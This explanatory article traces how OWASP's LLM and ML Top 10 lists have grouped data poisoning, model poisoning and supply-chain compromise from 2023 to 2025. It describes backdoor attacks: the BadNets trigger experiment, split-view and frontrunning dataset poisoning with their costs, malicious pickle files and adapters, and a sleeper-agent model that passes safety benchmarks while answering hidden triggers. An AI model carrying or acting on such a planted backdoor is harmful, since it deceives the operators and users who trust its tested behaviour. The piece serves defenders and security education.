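# How OWASP's Top 10 lists group data poisoning, model poisoning and supply-chain risk

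## What are the OWASP lists, and what do these three risks mean?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its "Top 10" lists, which each name ten serious risks in one kind of software. Two of these lists concern artificial intelligence. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM list) covers software built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 (the ML list) covers machine learning more broadly, including systems that classify images or detect intruders on a network.

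Both lists deal with tampering. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning), alter the model itself (model poisoning), or get a tampered component to the victim through a supplier (supply-chain compromise). These risks overlap, and OWASP has separated them differently across lists and editions.

### What a Top 10 list is for

OWASP started in December 2001 and became a US non-profit corporation in 2004. It now counts more than 275 active projects, which volunteers create and maintain. Its original Top 10 list, published in 2003, covers web applications. OWASP calls the list "primarily an awareness document" and a bare minimum for anyone who wants a coding or testing standard, though organizations have used it as an unofficial standard from the start. The list is difficult to use as a standard partly because it names risks, some of which are hard to test for. For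 instance, most forms of testing cannot establish that a program has an insecure design. OWASP therefore discourages vendors from claiming that a product covers the whole Top 10.

The LLM list has a similar purpose. OWASP (2024) described the 2025 edition as a guide for developers, security professionals and organizations deciding which risks to tackle first. It is not a full catalog of threats. For the first edition, contributors wrote up 43 distinct threats and voted them down to ten, according to the introduction to version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023). Because the number of places is fixed, the editors can add a risk when they merge two others, but must drop one when they split a risk in two.

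OWASP wrote version 1.1 mainly for developers, data scientists and security experts who design and build LLM applications. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also names software architects and chief information security officers, the executives who set security budgets and priorities. OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of that edition in its first 48 hours, which is a sign of interest but little evidence of how readers used it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, also includes the LLM list in its catalog of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD, *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*). FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, refers to individual entries of the ML list in its AI governance framework (FINOS, *OWASP ML Security Top 10*).

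### The editions

The LLM list began with one person. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 alone over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* (2023). OWASP approved the project that May. It has since published three editions:

| Edition of the LLM list | Date |
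|---|---|
| 2023 edition, version 1.0 | 1 August 2023 |
| 2023 edition, version 1.1 | 16 October 2023 |
| 2025 edition | 17 November 2024 |
| 2026 edition | 3 August 2026 |

The date of version 1.0 comes from the slides that OWASP (2023) issued with it. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) reports that the revision addressed 35 suggestions from the community and clarified the differences between related types of risk. There was no 2024 edition, but the 2025 edition came out in 2024. OWASP (2024) dates its download page 17 November, and the press release followed two days later.

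The ML list is a separate project with its own contributors' guide and numbering, from ML01:2023 to ML10:2023. It was available by August 2023, when Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) summarized it for developers. OWASP still marks it as a draft that is frequently modified. Its intended readers include machine-learning engineers and operators, and it covers ordinary security hygiene as well as deliberate attacks.

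### How a model gets into an application

Several parties handle an LLM before it answers a customer's question, and someone may be able to tamper with it at each step.

In pre-training, the first stage, a developer collects an enormous body of general text, much of it from the public web. A training algorithm then uses this text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior. The developer cannot read all of the text, so an attacker who can place documents in it can influence what the model learns without access to the developer's computers.

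In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, curated dataset, typically example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own support tickets. Here the attacker targets the curated dataset, which may sit on the company's servers or come from an outside vendor.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train an adapter instead: a small set of extra weights that modifies an existing model. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If $W$ is one of the model's original tables of weights, LoRA leaves $W$ alone and learns two much thinner tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds on:

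$$W' = W + BA$$

For a square table with 4,096 rows and columns, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical thickness of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 65,000. This small size makes the adapter easy to share, which also creates a risk. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* describes how operators can download an adapter and apply it to a model that is already running. A malicious adapter can change the behavior of a sound model, and a check on the original model's file would find nothing wrong.

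Most companies that build LLM applications do not train the underlying model. Many download one from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish models; Hugging Face is the largest. Hubs give weak assurances of provenance, the record of where a model came from and who has changed it. The "model card" usually published with a model documents it but does not guarantee its origin. OWASP notes that an attacker can take over a supplier's account on a hub or open an account with a similar name.

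A model file can also carry harmful code, even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights. Many developers have saved models in pickle, a file format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object, and an attacker can add others, such as instructions to copy passwords from the machine. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that the harmful code runs as soon as someone loads the file.

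Finally, an application may look up documents while it runs. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. To make this search work, it first converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar numbers for passages that have similar meanings. Someone who plants a false document in the store can change the application's answers without changing the model's weights. Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on the definition, because the model isn't trained on the planted document. OWASP's 2025 definition does include tampering with "embedding data", and the same edition has a separate entry on weaknesses in embeddings.

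### The three risks and the backdoor

Data poisoning means changing a model's behavior by tampering with the data it learns from. Model poisoning means changing that behavior by tampering with the model itself, for example by editing its weights. Poisoned data also changes the weights, but the developer's own training algorithm makes that change by learning from bad examples, whereas in model poisoning the attacker makes it. Some writers use "model poisoning" more broadly, for any process that yields a corrupted model.

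Supply-chain compromise is harm that comes through a component obtained from someone else. The component may be a dataset, a model, an adapter or an ordinary software package with no machine learning in it.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain word in a text or a mark in an image. The standard early demonstration is the road-sign experiment in *BadNets*. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who pays an outside party to train a model and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-back test images. Acting as a dishonest trainer, they took 8,612 images of US traffic signs, copied some, added a small picture at the bottom of each copied sign, and labeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They trained one model for each of three triggers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of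 a Post-it note.

All three models classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, so they would probably have passed the user's test. The bomb version was the easiest to detect, because its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed the drop. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

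Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on US signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the model might. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The effect was weaker than on US signs, but the user in this scenario had added no bad data. These image classifiers were far smaller than LLMs, but later researchers produced comparable behavior in language models. They called such models "sleeper agents", a phrase OWASP used in its 2025 edition.

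### Three questions about any attack

The road-sign experiment is hard to file under one heading. The researchers poisoned training data, but they also allowed for an attacker who sets the weights by hand, which would be model poisoning. The full title of their paper places the vulnerability in the "machine learning model supply chain", because the victim gets the model from somebody else.

The difficulty goes away if one separates three aspects of an attack: what the attacker altered (data, weights or code), how the alteration reached the victim (through the victim's own development pipeline or through a supplier), and what it does to the model (makes it generally worse, biases its answers or installs a backdoor). "Data poisoning" and "model poisoning" refer to what the attacker altered, "supply-chain compromise" refers to the route, and "backdoor" refers to the effect. A list that gives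 each of these terms its own entry will have overlapping entries, however carefully the editors word them.

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, which introduces the 2025 edition of OWASP's older list for web applications, says it is "basically impossible" to create ten categories without some overlap. The list sorts risks by root cause rather than symptom where possible, because a cause tells readers what to fix. For a tampered model, this rule suggests that "backdoor" is a poor heading because it is a symptom, but it does not settle whether the root cause of a bad download is the poisoned dataset or the decision to trust the publisher.

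Suppose a delivery company downloads a small language model from a hub to sort its incoming email. The model does well in tests, but nobody at the company knows that any message containing the phrase "blue harbor invoice" makes it mark the sender's refund as approved. The table lists several ways an attacker might have arranged this, along with a different attack that uses the same download.

| What happened | What the attacker altered | Route | Effect | Names that fit |
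|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher put doctored examples in the fine-tuning data, then uploaded the model | Data | Supplier | Backdoor | Data poisoning; supply-chain compromise |
| The publisher edited the weights directly, then uploaded the model | Weights | Supplier | Backdoor | Model poisoning; supply-chain compromise |
| The download was clean, but an employee doctored the company's own fine-tuning data | Data | Own pipeline | Backdoor | Data poisoning |
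| The publisher hid harmful code in a pickle file and left the weights alone | Code | Supplier | None on the model; the code attacks the computer | Supply-chain compromise |

The delivery company could not tell whether a publisher had doctored the data or edited the weights, because it receives only a file of numbers and never sees the dataset behind it. In either case, its options are to find out who the publisher is and to test how the model behaves, though tests will miss a trigger nobody thinks to try. OWASP recommends checking digital signatures and file hashes, which show whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. These checks would catch a stranger who swapped the file along the way, but not a dishonest publisher, whose signature would be genuine.

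The company can investigate the employee's attack much more easily, because the doctored examples are on its own servers. Staff can search the dataset, compare it with earlier versions and look up who changed it.

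## How did the 2023 LLM list divide the risks?

The 2023 edition of the LLM list had separate entries for poisoned training data (LLM03) and compromised suppliers (LLM05), but none for model poisoning. The two entries nominally separated tampering with data from trusting the wrong supplier, but they overlapped, mainly because both covered backdoors.

### From the first draft to the final ten

In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book on LLM security, Steve Wilson describes how he produced version 0.1 of the list. He collected research papers, summarized them with ChatGPT, and then asked ChatGPT for a draft in the style of OWASP's web-application list. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list, without mentioning that ChatGPT had generated most of it.

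ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* reproduced that draft's ten entries. Training data poisoning came last, with a one-line description that mentioned backdoors. No entry covered the supply chain. Several entries, such as improper error handling and insufficient access controls, could apply to any kind of software.

Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people to take an interest, but 260 had joined the expert group by the time ReversingLabs interviewed him. The group gave itself eight weeks to finish. Members brainstormed for a month and cut the 43 proposals to ten in several rounds of voting. Each entry then had its own sub-team, which worked on it and put it through public review. According to OWASP, each sub-team had at least 12 experts by the release candidate, version 0.9.

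The contributors ranked the risks using their own judgment. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they weighed each risk's sophistication and its relevance to how people use LLMs. They put prompt injection first because it threatens every application, whatever model it uses. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the text that an LLM reads. After version 1.1 came out, Wilson told Security Boulevard, in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap*, that the group wanted better data on each risk's likelihood and severity, and that this would almost certainly lead it to redefine some categories.

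The two entries changed places and contents along the way. Trend Micro dates the first draft to May 2023.

| Version | Date | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Which of the two entries mentions backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | May 2023 | 10th | No entry | Training data poisoning |
| 0.5 | 1 July 2023 | 3rd | 5th | Supply chain |
| 0.9 | July 2023 | 3rd | 5th | Both |
| 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | 3rd | 5th | Both |

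In version 0.5, OWASP treated training data poisoning mostly as a source of misinformation. It put backdoors under Supply Chain, in two scenarios where an attacker tampers with either a public dataset or a copy of a public model such as LLaMA and leaves it for others to use. Version 0.9 restored the word "backdoors" to the definition of training data poisoning and kept both scenarios under Supply Chain. OWASP did not explain the change. A plausible reason is that each sub-team described its risk in full without checking what the others had already covered.

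For version 0.9, the contributors combined two risks from the previous draft and gave the free place to one that had narrowly missed the list. Judging by the titles, they merged Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins into Insecure Plugin Design, and added Model Theft. They kept poisoning and supply chain as separate entries, and both kept their places in version 1.0.

### LLM03: Training Data Poisoning

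In version 1.1, OWASP's *LLM03* defines training data poisoning as manipulating pre-training data, or the data used in fine-tuning or embedding, to introduce "vulnerabilities", "backdoors or biases". The definition specifies what the attacker alters and how that affects the model, but not how the poisoned data gets there, so a poisoned dataset counts whether it came from an employee or a supplier.

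Two months earlier, version 1.0 had referred to manipulating "the data or fine-tuning process", which could arguably include an attacker who altered the training code but not the data. Version 1.1 refers only to data used in that process. The revision widened the entry to embedding data but made it a worse fit for tampering with the model itself.

The entry lists five examples, some of which involve no attacker. A user may unwittingly feed confidential information into the training data, which the model then repeats to someone else. A developer may train a model on unchecked data. The clearest deliberate case is a competitor who writes false documents for the model to learn from.

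In all four attack scenarios, bad content gets into the training data and comes out in the model's answers, where it misleads or prejudices users. One scenario starts with prompt injection. If a developer trains the model on what customers type, a customer can plant false material by typing it. None of the scenarios describes a backdoor, so a reader who wanted to know what one looks like in a language model had to follow the links at the end of the entry.

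Most of the recommended controls are for people who train models. OWASP advises them to trace where the data came from, check that the sources are legitimate, filter out statistical outliers, and use network controls to keep the model from collecting data it shouldn't. During training, they should also watch the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the training examples. OWASP also links to AutoPoison, a set of test attacks in which poisoned examples teach a model to promote a brand or refuse requests.

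A company that has downloaded a finished model can do little of this. It can read the model card, test the model on chosen inputs, have people review the answers, and set an alert for when too many look skewed. These checks are useful against a generally biased model but much weaker against a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

Version 1.1 names split-view and frontrunning poisoning as examples of how an attacker might plant false documents. Both techniques come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which examined how an attacker could get false data into a training set. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and had studied the effects.

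Split-view poisoning exploits the way people distribute very large image datasets. Because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, the maintainer often publishes only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years later, after some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and put up different images, which every later user will download under the original captions. The maintainer and those users have then seen different versions of the same dataset.

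The attack was cheap. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten datasets and ranked those for sale by how many images an attacker would control per dollar. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

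Although these shares are small, attackers in earlier experiments often needed to poison only 0.01% of the data to plant a backdoor or force a particular mistake. The comparison slightly overstates what the buyer of an expired domain can do, because some of those experiments let the attacker change captions as well as images, while the buyer controls only the images.

Frontrunning poisoning works on datasets copied from a public website at regular intervals, such as the Wikipedia snapshots that many developers use. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, and an attacker could work out to the minute when it would reach a given page. An edit made just before then would go into the snapshot and stay there even after a volunteer corrected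 the live page.

The researchers showed that these attacks were feasible but did not carry them out, and at the time they knew of no real poisoning of a dataset on this scale. They also proposed defenses. To stop split-view poisoning, a maintainer can publish a hash of each image for users to check their downloads against, though this also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Against frontrunning, a website can randomize the order of its snapshots or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended hash checks, so the prices are best read as a measure of how exposed these datasets were in 2022 and 2023.

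OWASP had good reason to put both techniques under LLM03, because the attacker alters training data. But the poisoned data reaches the victim through an honest supplier. The best defense against split-view poisoning is to check that a download matches what the supplier meant to provide, which is a standard supply-chain control.

### LLM05: Supply Chain Vulnerabilities

Most programs depend on packages that other people wrote, and a flaw in one package affects everybody who uses it. OWASP's *LLM05* extends this familiar security concern to third-party pre-trained models and training data, which it describes as open to "tampering and poisoning attacks".

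The entry's seven scenarios cover several kinds of risk. Two involve ordinary code. One is about a vulnerable Python library, which OWASP connects to OpenAI's first data breach, and the other is about a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. A third scenario involves a plugin that gives travelers fake flight links. In a fourth, a supplier's employee steals data or code. In a fifth, a model operator changes its terms so that it trains on customers' data unless they opt out.

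The remaining two scenarios involve what OWASP calls a "back door". In one, an attacker poisons a public model for economic analysis and social research so that it generates fake news, then publishes it on a hub such as Hugging Face. In the other, an attacker poisons public datasets so that models fine-tuned on them subtly favor certain companies.

Neither description includes a trigger. A model that always favors one company is biased, whereas the backdoored road-sign models gave a wrong answer only when the sticker was present. Version 0.9 came closer to this stricter meaning of "backdoor", because its attacker planted a backdoor in a model and exploited it after the victim started using the model. The scenario with the public datasets fits the definition of LLM03 whether the behavior is called a backdoor or a bias, because the definition covers manipulating fine-tuning data to introduce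 either one.

Unlike the controls in LLM03, these suit a company that buys or downloads most of its components. It should vet and regularly audit its suppliers, scan for known flaws, install patches, and use digital signatures for external models and code. It should also keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of every component in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, the company can quickly check the SBOM to see whether it uses that package.

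But OWASP warned that SBOMs did not then cover models or datasets, which could carry a backdoor. For companies with their own models, it recommended repositories that track data, models and experiments. Yet in LLM03 of the same document, OWASP tells readers to document their training data with an "ML-BOM", a bill of materials for machine learning, and links to its own CycloneDX standard. The two passages are compatible if an ML-BOM is separate from an SBOM. Still, someone who read only LLM05 would have thought that no such inventory existed, apart from a link to a news story about the US Army's interest in one.

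The gap took years to narrow, and in the 2025 edition OWASP still called bills of materials for AI "an emerging area". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already argued in 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should include models and their data. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies backed the idea in a 2025 vision statement and 2026 guidelines.

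### Did the 2023 edition cover only data poisoning?

Security companies explaining the 2025 edition to customers often described model poisoning as new. According to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the category had previously "focused solely on data poisoning". That is a fair description of LLM03 in the 2023 list, whose title and definition are both about data. Tenable uses "model poisoning" unusually, to mean corrupting a deployed model through malicious inputs.

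It is misleading about the edition as a whole. LLM05 covered poisoned models from hubs, as it had since the draft of 1 July 2023, and LLM03 already named backdoors as a possible result of poisoned data. Both entries cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which the company Mithril Security put an altered model on Hugging Face to spread false information.

Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* describes the 2025 edition as extending data poisoning to pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval from outside sources, and as drawing attention to poisoned models in shared repositories. But version 1.1 had already named pre-training and fine-tuning, and LLM05 had covered the shared models. The claim about retrieval is stronger. Version 1.1 includes embedding data but describes embeddings as numbers used to train a language model, so it isn't clear that this covers a false document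 in a store that an application searches while it runs.

The misunderstanding is forgivable, because OWASP made the poisoned model harder to notice in later versions. The examples in version 0.9 include using a "poisoned or tampered" model for fine-tuning. By version 1.1 this had become a "vulnerable" model, which sounds more like a programming error than an attack. The short summary of LLM05 at the front of OWASP's document mentions neither poisoning nor backdoors. The entry's opening description warns that third-party models can be poisoned, but the entry mentions backdoors only in its scenarios.

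LLM05 refers readers to LLM03, Training Data Poisoning, for ways to detect tampering in supplied models and data. LLM03 never names LLM05, although its first control is to verify the supply chain of the training data. The reading lists don't follow the division between the two entries. In *BadNets*, researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning training images, but the paper is listed only under LLM05.

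The 2023 edition had no category for model poisoning that doesn't involve a supplier. Suppose an employee secretly edits the weights of a model that the company trained itself. LLM03 covers data, and LLM05 covers third-party components and services. LLM10, Model Theft, covers copying a model, which the employee hasn't done.

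## What did the 2025 LLM list merge, and what did it leave apart?

In the 2025 edition, OWASP changed the title Training Data Poisoning to Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04:2025). The new title could cover an employee secretly editing the weights of the company's own model, a case that no 2023 entry covered. The entry's text changed much less than its title: OWASP still defined only data poisoning there and put most of its new material on altered models in a separate entry, Supply Chain (LLM03:2025).

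For the 2025 list, OWASP took the 2023 entry on data poisoning, added "model" to the title and a paragraph to the description, and kept most of the rest in shorter form. This was hardly a merger, because the 2023 list had no entry on model poisoning, and none of the new entries that volunteers proposed in 2024 had that name.

### How OWASP revised the list in 2024

OWASP (2024) published a timetable for the revision in April 2024. Volunteers would vote on the existing entries, propose new ones between 15 May and 15 June, and vote on the proposals in the second half of June. The organizers would then merge and cut proposals until 1 August, hold a vote on the ranking, and publish on 1 October. Steve Wilson stayed on as project lead, and Ads Dawson, who had led the version 1.1 release, took charge of the new list.

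By mid-June, volunteers had submitted 34 candidates, which OWASP (2024) summarized in its June newsletter. The editor, Krishna Sankar, wondered whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or even a Top 40. Three candidates rewrote existing entries (Prompt Injection, Overreliance and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities). None rewrote Training Data Poisoning, although the teams behind existing entries could also revise them separately.

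Two candidates resembled model poisoning. Backdoor Attacks covered "hidden triggers" that an attacker embeds during training to cause harmful actions on specific inputs. Malicious LLM Tuner described someone skilled at manipulating a model, but in OWASP's summary this person adjusts configuration settings, not weights.

OWASP (2024) reported the first results in July. Prompt injection remained a very high priority. Voters also showed growing interest in agents (LLMs that act with some independence), retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and leaks of the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model). The newsletter's written summary of these trends doesn't mention backdoors or poisoning.

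By September the work was about four weeks late and the candidate list was down to 13 entries. OWASP (2024) said it was consolidating two of them but did not name them. Model poisoning had never been a candidate, so the two were not data and model poisoning.

On 27 September, while the list was still changing, the project's wiki page, OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), had one table for entries that grew out of the 2023 list and another for "emerging candidates" that could still be promoted. Data and Model Poisoning was in the table of existing entries. Backdoor Attacks was an emerging candidate, along with RAG, System Prompt Leakage and Insecure Design. Dawson led the work on both Data and Model Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks.

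The new title was already in use while Backdoor Attacks was still a candidate, so OWASP probably didn't add "model" to make room for a rejected entry on backdoors. The people in charge of each entry also had instructions on the wiki to fix "nonsensical" titles and avoid words such as "insecure". Those instructions explain why Insecure Output Handling became Improper Output Handling, but not why OWASP added "model" to the poisoning entry's title.

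### What happened to Backdoor Attacks

In October OWASP held a final vote that let people choose 10 of 12 candidates. The newsletter announcing the vote named three "key new entries": Backdoor Attacks, RAG and System Prompt Leakage (OWASP, 2024). Voting closed on 15 October, and the team settled the list at a meeting eight days later, according to the summary of OWASP's *Meeting October 23 2024 Finalizing The 2025 Top 10 And More!* (2024). RAG and System Prompt Leakage became entries, but Backdoor Attacks did not.

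Backdoor Attacks and Insecure Design appear to have been the only two candidates on the ballot that missed the 2025 list, based on a reconstruction from the wiki. The wiki's table of existing entries has nine names, one of which, Insecure Plugin Design, OWASP had marked for removal. The other eight and the four emerging candidates make 12, the number on the ballot. All eight appear in the 2025 edition, some with new titles, and two of the four emerging candidates fill the remaining places. The reconstruction may not be exact, because the October newsletter still mentions Insecure Plugin Design in an informal comparison of the lists.

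The newsletters don't include a vote count for Backdoor Attacks or a reason for its exclusion, so any explanation is inference. Voters may have cared more about the other new candidates. OWASP wrote in the 2025 edition's opening letter that the community had asked for guidance on RAG and had "highly requested" an entry on system prompts. Voters may also have thought Backdoor Attacks was redundant, because the poisoning entry had named backdoors as a possible result since 2023.

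Overlap alone would not have ruled it out. OWASP (2024) quoted Wilson in its November newsletter as having "never been bothered" by some overlap between entries. He saw the document as a way to get people thinking about risks, not as a set of mutually exclusive categories. In the newsletter, OWASP also described the document as "a top list, not an everything list" and warned against diluting it to make it complete. Under that policy, two entries may overlap, but each must be important enough to be in the top ten.

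The candidate's subject also changed more than its name. In June, OWASP described a trigger that the model learns during training. By October, the newsletter described backdoor attacks as "embedding malicious code" during the model's lifecycle. These are different attacks, because a learned trigger changes the model's answers while malicious code attacks the computer. They are easy to confuse because people in ordinary software security often use "backdoor" to mean hidden access to a computer. LLM04:2025 covers both attacks in the same paragraph.

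In the list's opening letter, which Wilson and Dawson signed, OWASP explained why it had expanded Denial of Service into Unbounded Consumption, added entries on embeddings and system prompts, and enlarged Excessive Agency, which concerns models with too much power to act. The letter doesn't mention the new poisoning title, even though Dawson had led that entry. OWASP listed the same four changes in its press release, which doesn't mention the new title either.

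In LLM04:2025, OWASP added references on model repositories as a target for attackers, malicious models on Hugging Face, and the dangers of pickle files, so the contributors may have widened the title because they were worried about the models that developers were downloading. But that concern would have fit equally well in the Supply Chain entry, which OWASP also expanded.

The evidence behind the new edition is also unclear. In 2023 Wilson wanted better data on the likelihood and severity of each risk. OWASP asked security professionals, companies and researchers to contribute data between 20 May and 30 June 2024, and the July newsletter said the new list would be based on it. But the opening letter credits brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners, and does not mention a dataset. The 2025 grouping therefore seems to rest mainly on contributors' judgment, as the 2023 grouping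 did.

### What changed in the poisoning entry

The table compares the poisoning entry in version 1.1 with its successor.

| Part of the entry | Training Data Poisoning (LLM03:2023) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04:2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening definition | Manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data | The same |
| Backdoors | Named as a possible result | Also explained: the model behaves normally until a trigger appears |
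| Harmful code in model files | Not covered | A warning about malicious pickle files |
| Common examples | Five, all about data | Five, all about data |
| Attack scenarios | Four, none with a backdoor | Much the same four, plus one with a backdoor |
| "Sleeper agent" | Absent | In the last sentence of the description |

OWASP opens LLM04:2025 by defining data poisoning but never defines model poisoning. The next paragraph describes how poisoned data can enter at different stages of a model's life. It classifies data poisoning as an "integrity attack" because it involves tampering with training data. An integrity attack makes a system less trustworthy without necessarily stealing anything or shutting it down.

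The five common examples all concern data that a model takes in. In the first, attackers introduce harmful data during training. The others are harmful content in the training process, users who unknowingly supply confidential information, unverified training data, and weak access restrictions that let a model take in unsafe data. The second example comes closest to model poisoning, but even there the attacker only supplies content for the model to learn from, and the training algorithm sets the weights.

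OWASP introduced an error when it shortened the examples. It now describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning as exploiting "model training dynamics", but Carlini and colleagues had shown that both attacks corrupt the data before training begins, regardless of how the developer trains the model. A reader who took the new wording literally might look for the problem in the training algorithm and neglect to check the downloaded data.

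Nearly everything new in the description is in its third paragraph. OWASP first warns there about malicious pickle files, which it accurately presents as a risk "beyond data poisoning". The passage that covers models as files in the most detail is therefore not about model poisoning. OWASP connects the risk with shared repositories, so the warning would fit just as well under Supply Chain.

The same paragraph describes backdoors much better than the 2023 edition did, whose scenarios left out the trigger. OWASP now explains that a backdoor may leave a model's behavior unchanged until a trigger appears, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing. Such a model could become a "sleeper agent", a phrase from a paper by Anthropic researchers that OWASP added to the reading list.

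In the new scenario, an attacker uses poisoning to plant a backdoor trigger, which could lead to "authentication bypass, data exfiltration or hidden command execution". A model that only writes text can't do most of this alone. The application around it must give it some authority, for example by letting it decide whether a caller has proved their identity or by running the commands it writes. The damage therefore depends partly on a design choice that OWASP covers under Excessive Agency.

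OWASP also cut or reworded some useful advice from version 1.1 when it wrote LLM04:2025. Version 1.1 included advice to verify the supply chain of training data, check model cards, and have people review a model's answers, along with a link to AutoPoison, the set of test attacks. The supply-chain instruction became advice to track where data came from and how it changed. This involves similar work, but the new wording no longer suggests that another entry might help.

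In the November newsletter, Wilson called an entry's description "the most important thing to get right", because readers must understand why a risk matters before they look for solutions. By that standard, LLM04:2025 covers backdoors well but is weak on model poisoning, since it doesn't explain how someone could change a model without touching its training data.

### What went to Supply Chain

The title of LLM04 implies a distinction between changing the data and changing the model's weights, but the explanation is in LLM03:2025. There OWASP writes that a vulnerable model can result from poisoned datasets or from "direct model tampering", and gives the example of ROME, a technique for editing particular facts in a model's weights. Buyers struggle to spot either kind of tampering because a model is a "binary black box", and OWASP explains that examining its file without running it reveals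 little about how it will behave.

The entry's focus shifted toward tampered models. Only one of its seven scenarios involved a tampered model in 2023, while eight of the 13 in 2025 involve a tampered model or adapter. OWASP dropped the scenarios about a travel plugin with fake flight links and a supplier's employee who stole data, but kept those about a vulnerable Python library, poisoned public datasets and a change in a model operator's terms.

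Several of the new scenarios concern adapters. In one, an attacker gets into a supplier's systems and alters an adapter during production. The adapter is meant for a model that runs on users' own devices, and once someone combines the two, the attacker can secretly influence the model's answers.

Model merging creates a similar problem. Developers can combine the weights of several models into a new one without training it from scratch. OWASP notes that merged models had topped a public leaderboard for open LLMs, and warns that attackers could use merging to get around reviews. A merged model can inherit something harmful from any of the models it combines, so a reviewer who checks only the best-known one may miss it.

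Developers also use online services to convert models between file formats. The security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could manipulate a conversion service on Hugging Face and insert malicious code into models. The service converted files to Safetensors, a format that stores numbers without the executable instructions that make pickle dangerous. Developers who used it to make their models safer had to trust another intermediary.

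Other scenarios depend on false identity. After the popular model WizardLM was removed, an attacker could exploit the continuing demand by publishing a fake under the same name, with malware and backdoors inside. An attacker could also take a mobile app apart, replace its model with a tampered version, and persuade people to install the altered app. OWASP links this scenario to research on 116 Google Play apps, including cash-recognition and parental-control apps. Those apps used predictive models, not LLMs, so the research shows that the method is practical but is weaker evidence about the risk to chatbots.

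One scenario would fit LLM04 especially well. An attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove its safety features and make it good at insurance work. The attacker also trains in a backdoor, so that the model scores highly on safety benchmarks but responds to "very targeted triggers", then publishes it on Hugging Face. This is the closest either entry comes to a full example of a sleeper agent, but the phrase appears only in LLM04.

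OWASP uses "back door" more loosely elsewhere in Supply Chain, where it kept the 2023 scenario of poisoned public datasets, which involves no trigger. The 2025 edition therefore uses the term strictly in one entry and loosely in the other.

In LLM03 (Supply Chain), OWASP tells readers that LLM04 (Data and Model Poisoning) discusses some of the same risks, and that LLM03 "focuses on the supply-chain aspect". This division is reasonable because LLM04 concerns what an attacker altered and LLM03 concerns how it arrived. But LLM04 has no matching note. Someone who starts there, because it sounds like the right place for a tampered model, isn't directed to LLM03, which has most of the examples.

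### How the controls differ

OWASP recommends ten controls in each entry. The table groups the main ones by purpose.

| Purpose | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04:2025) | Supply Chain (LLM03:2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Know the origin of components | Record where data came from and how it changed | Keep a signed inventory of components; consider a bill of materials for AI |
| Choose whom to trust | Vet data vendors | Vet data sources and suppliers, including their terms and privacy policies |
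| Detect changes | Keep versions of datasets and compare them | Check signatures and file hashes of supplied models |
| Test the model | Attack it in exercises, watch the training loss, flag unusual answers | Attack a third-party model in exercises before choosing it, especially in its intended use |
| Limit exposure | Restrict the data sources that the model can reach | Monitor shared development environments; encrypt models on users' devices |
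| Repair or maintain | Store user-supplied information where staff can change it without retraining | Patch outdated components and use maintained models |

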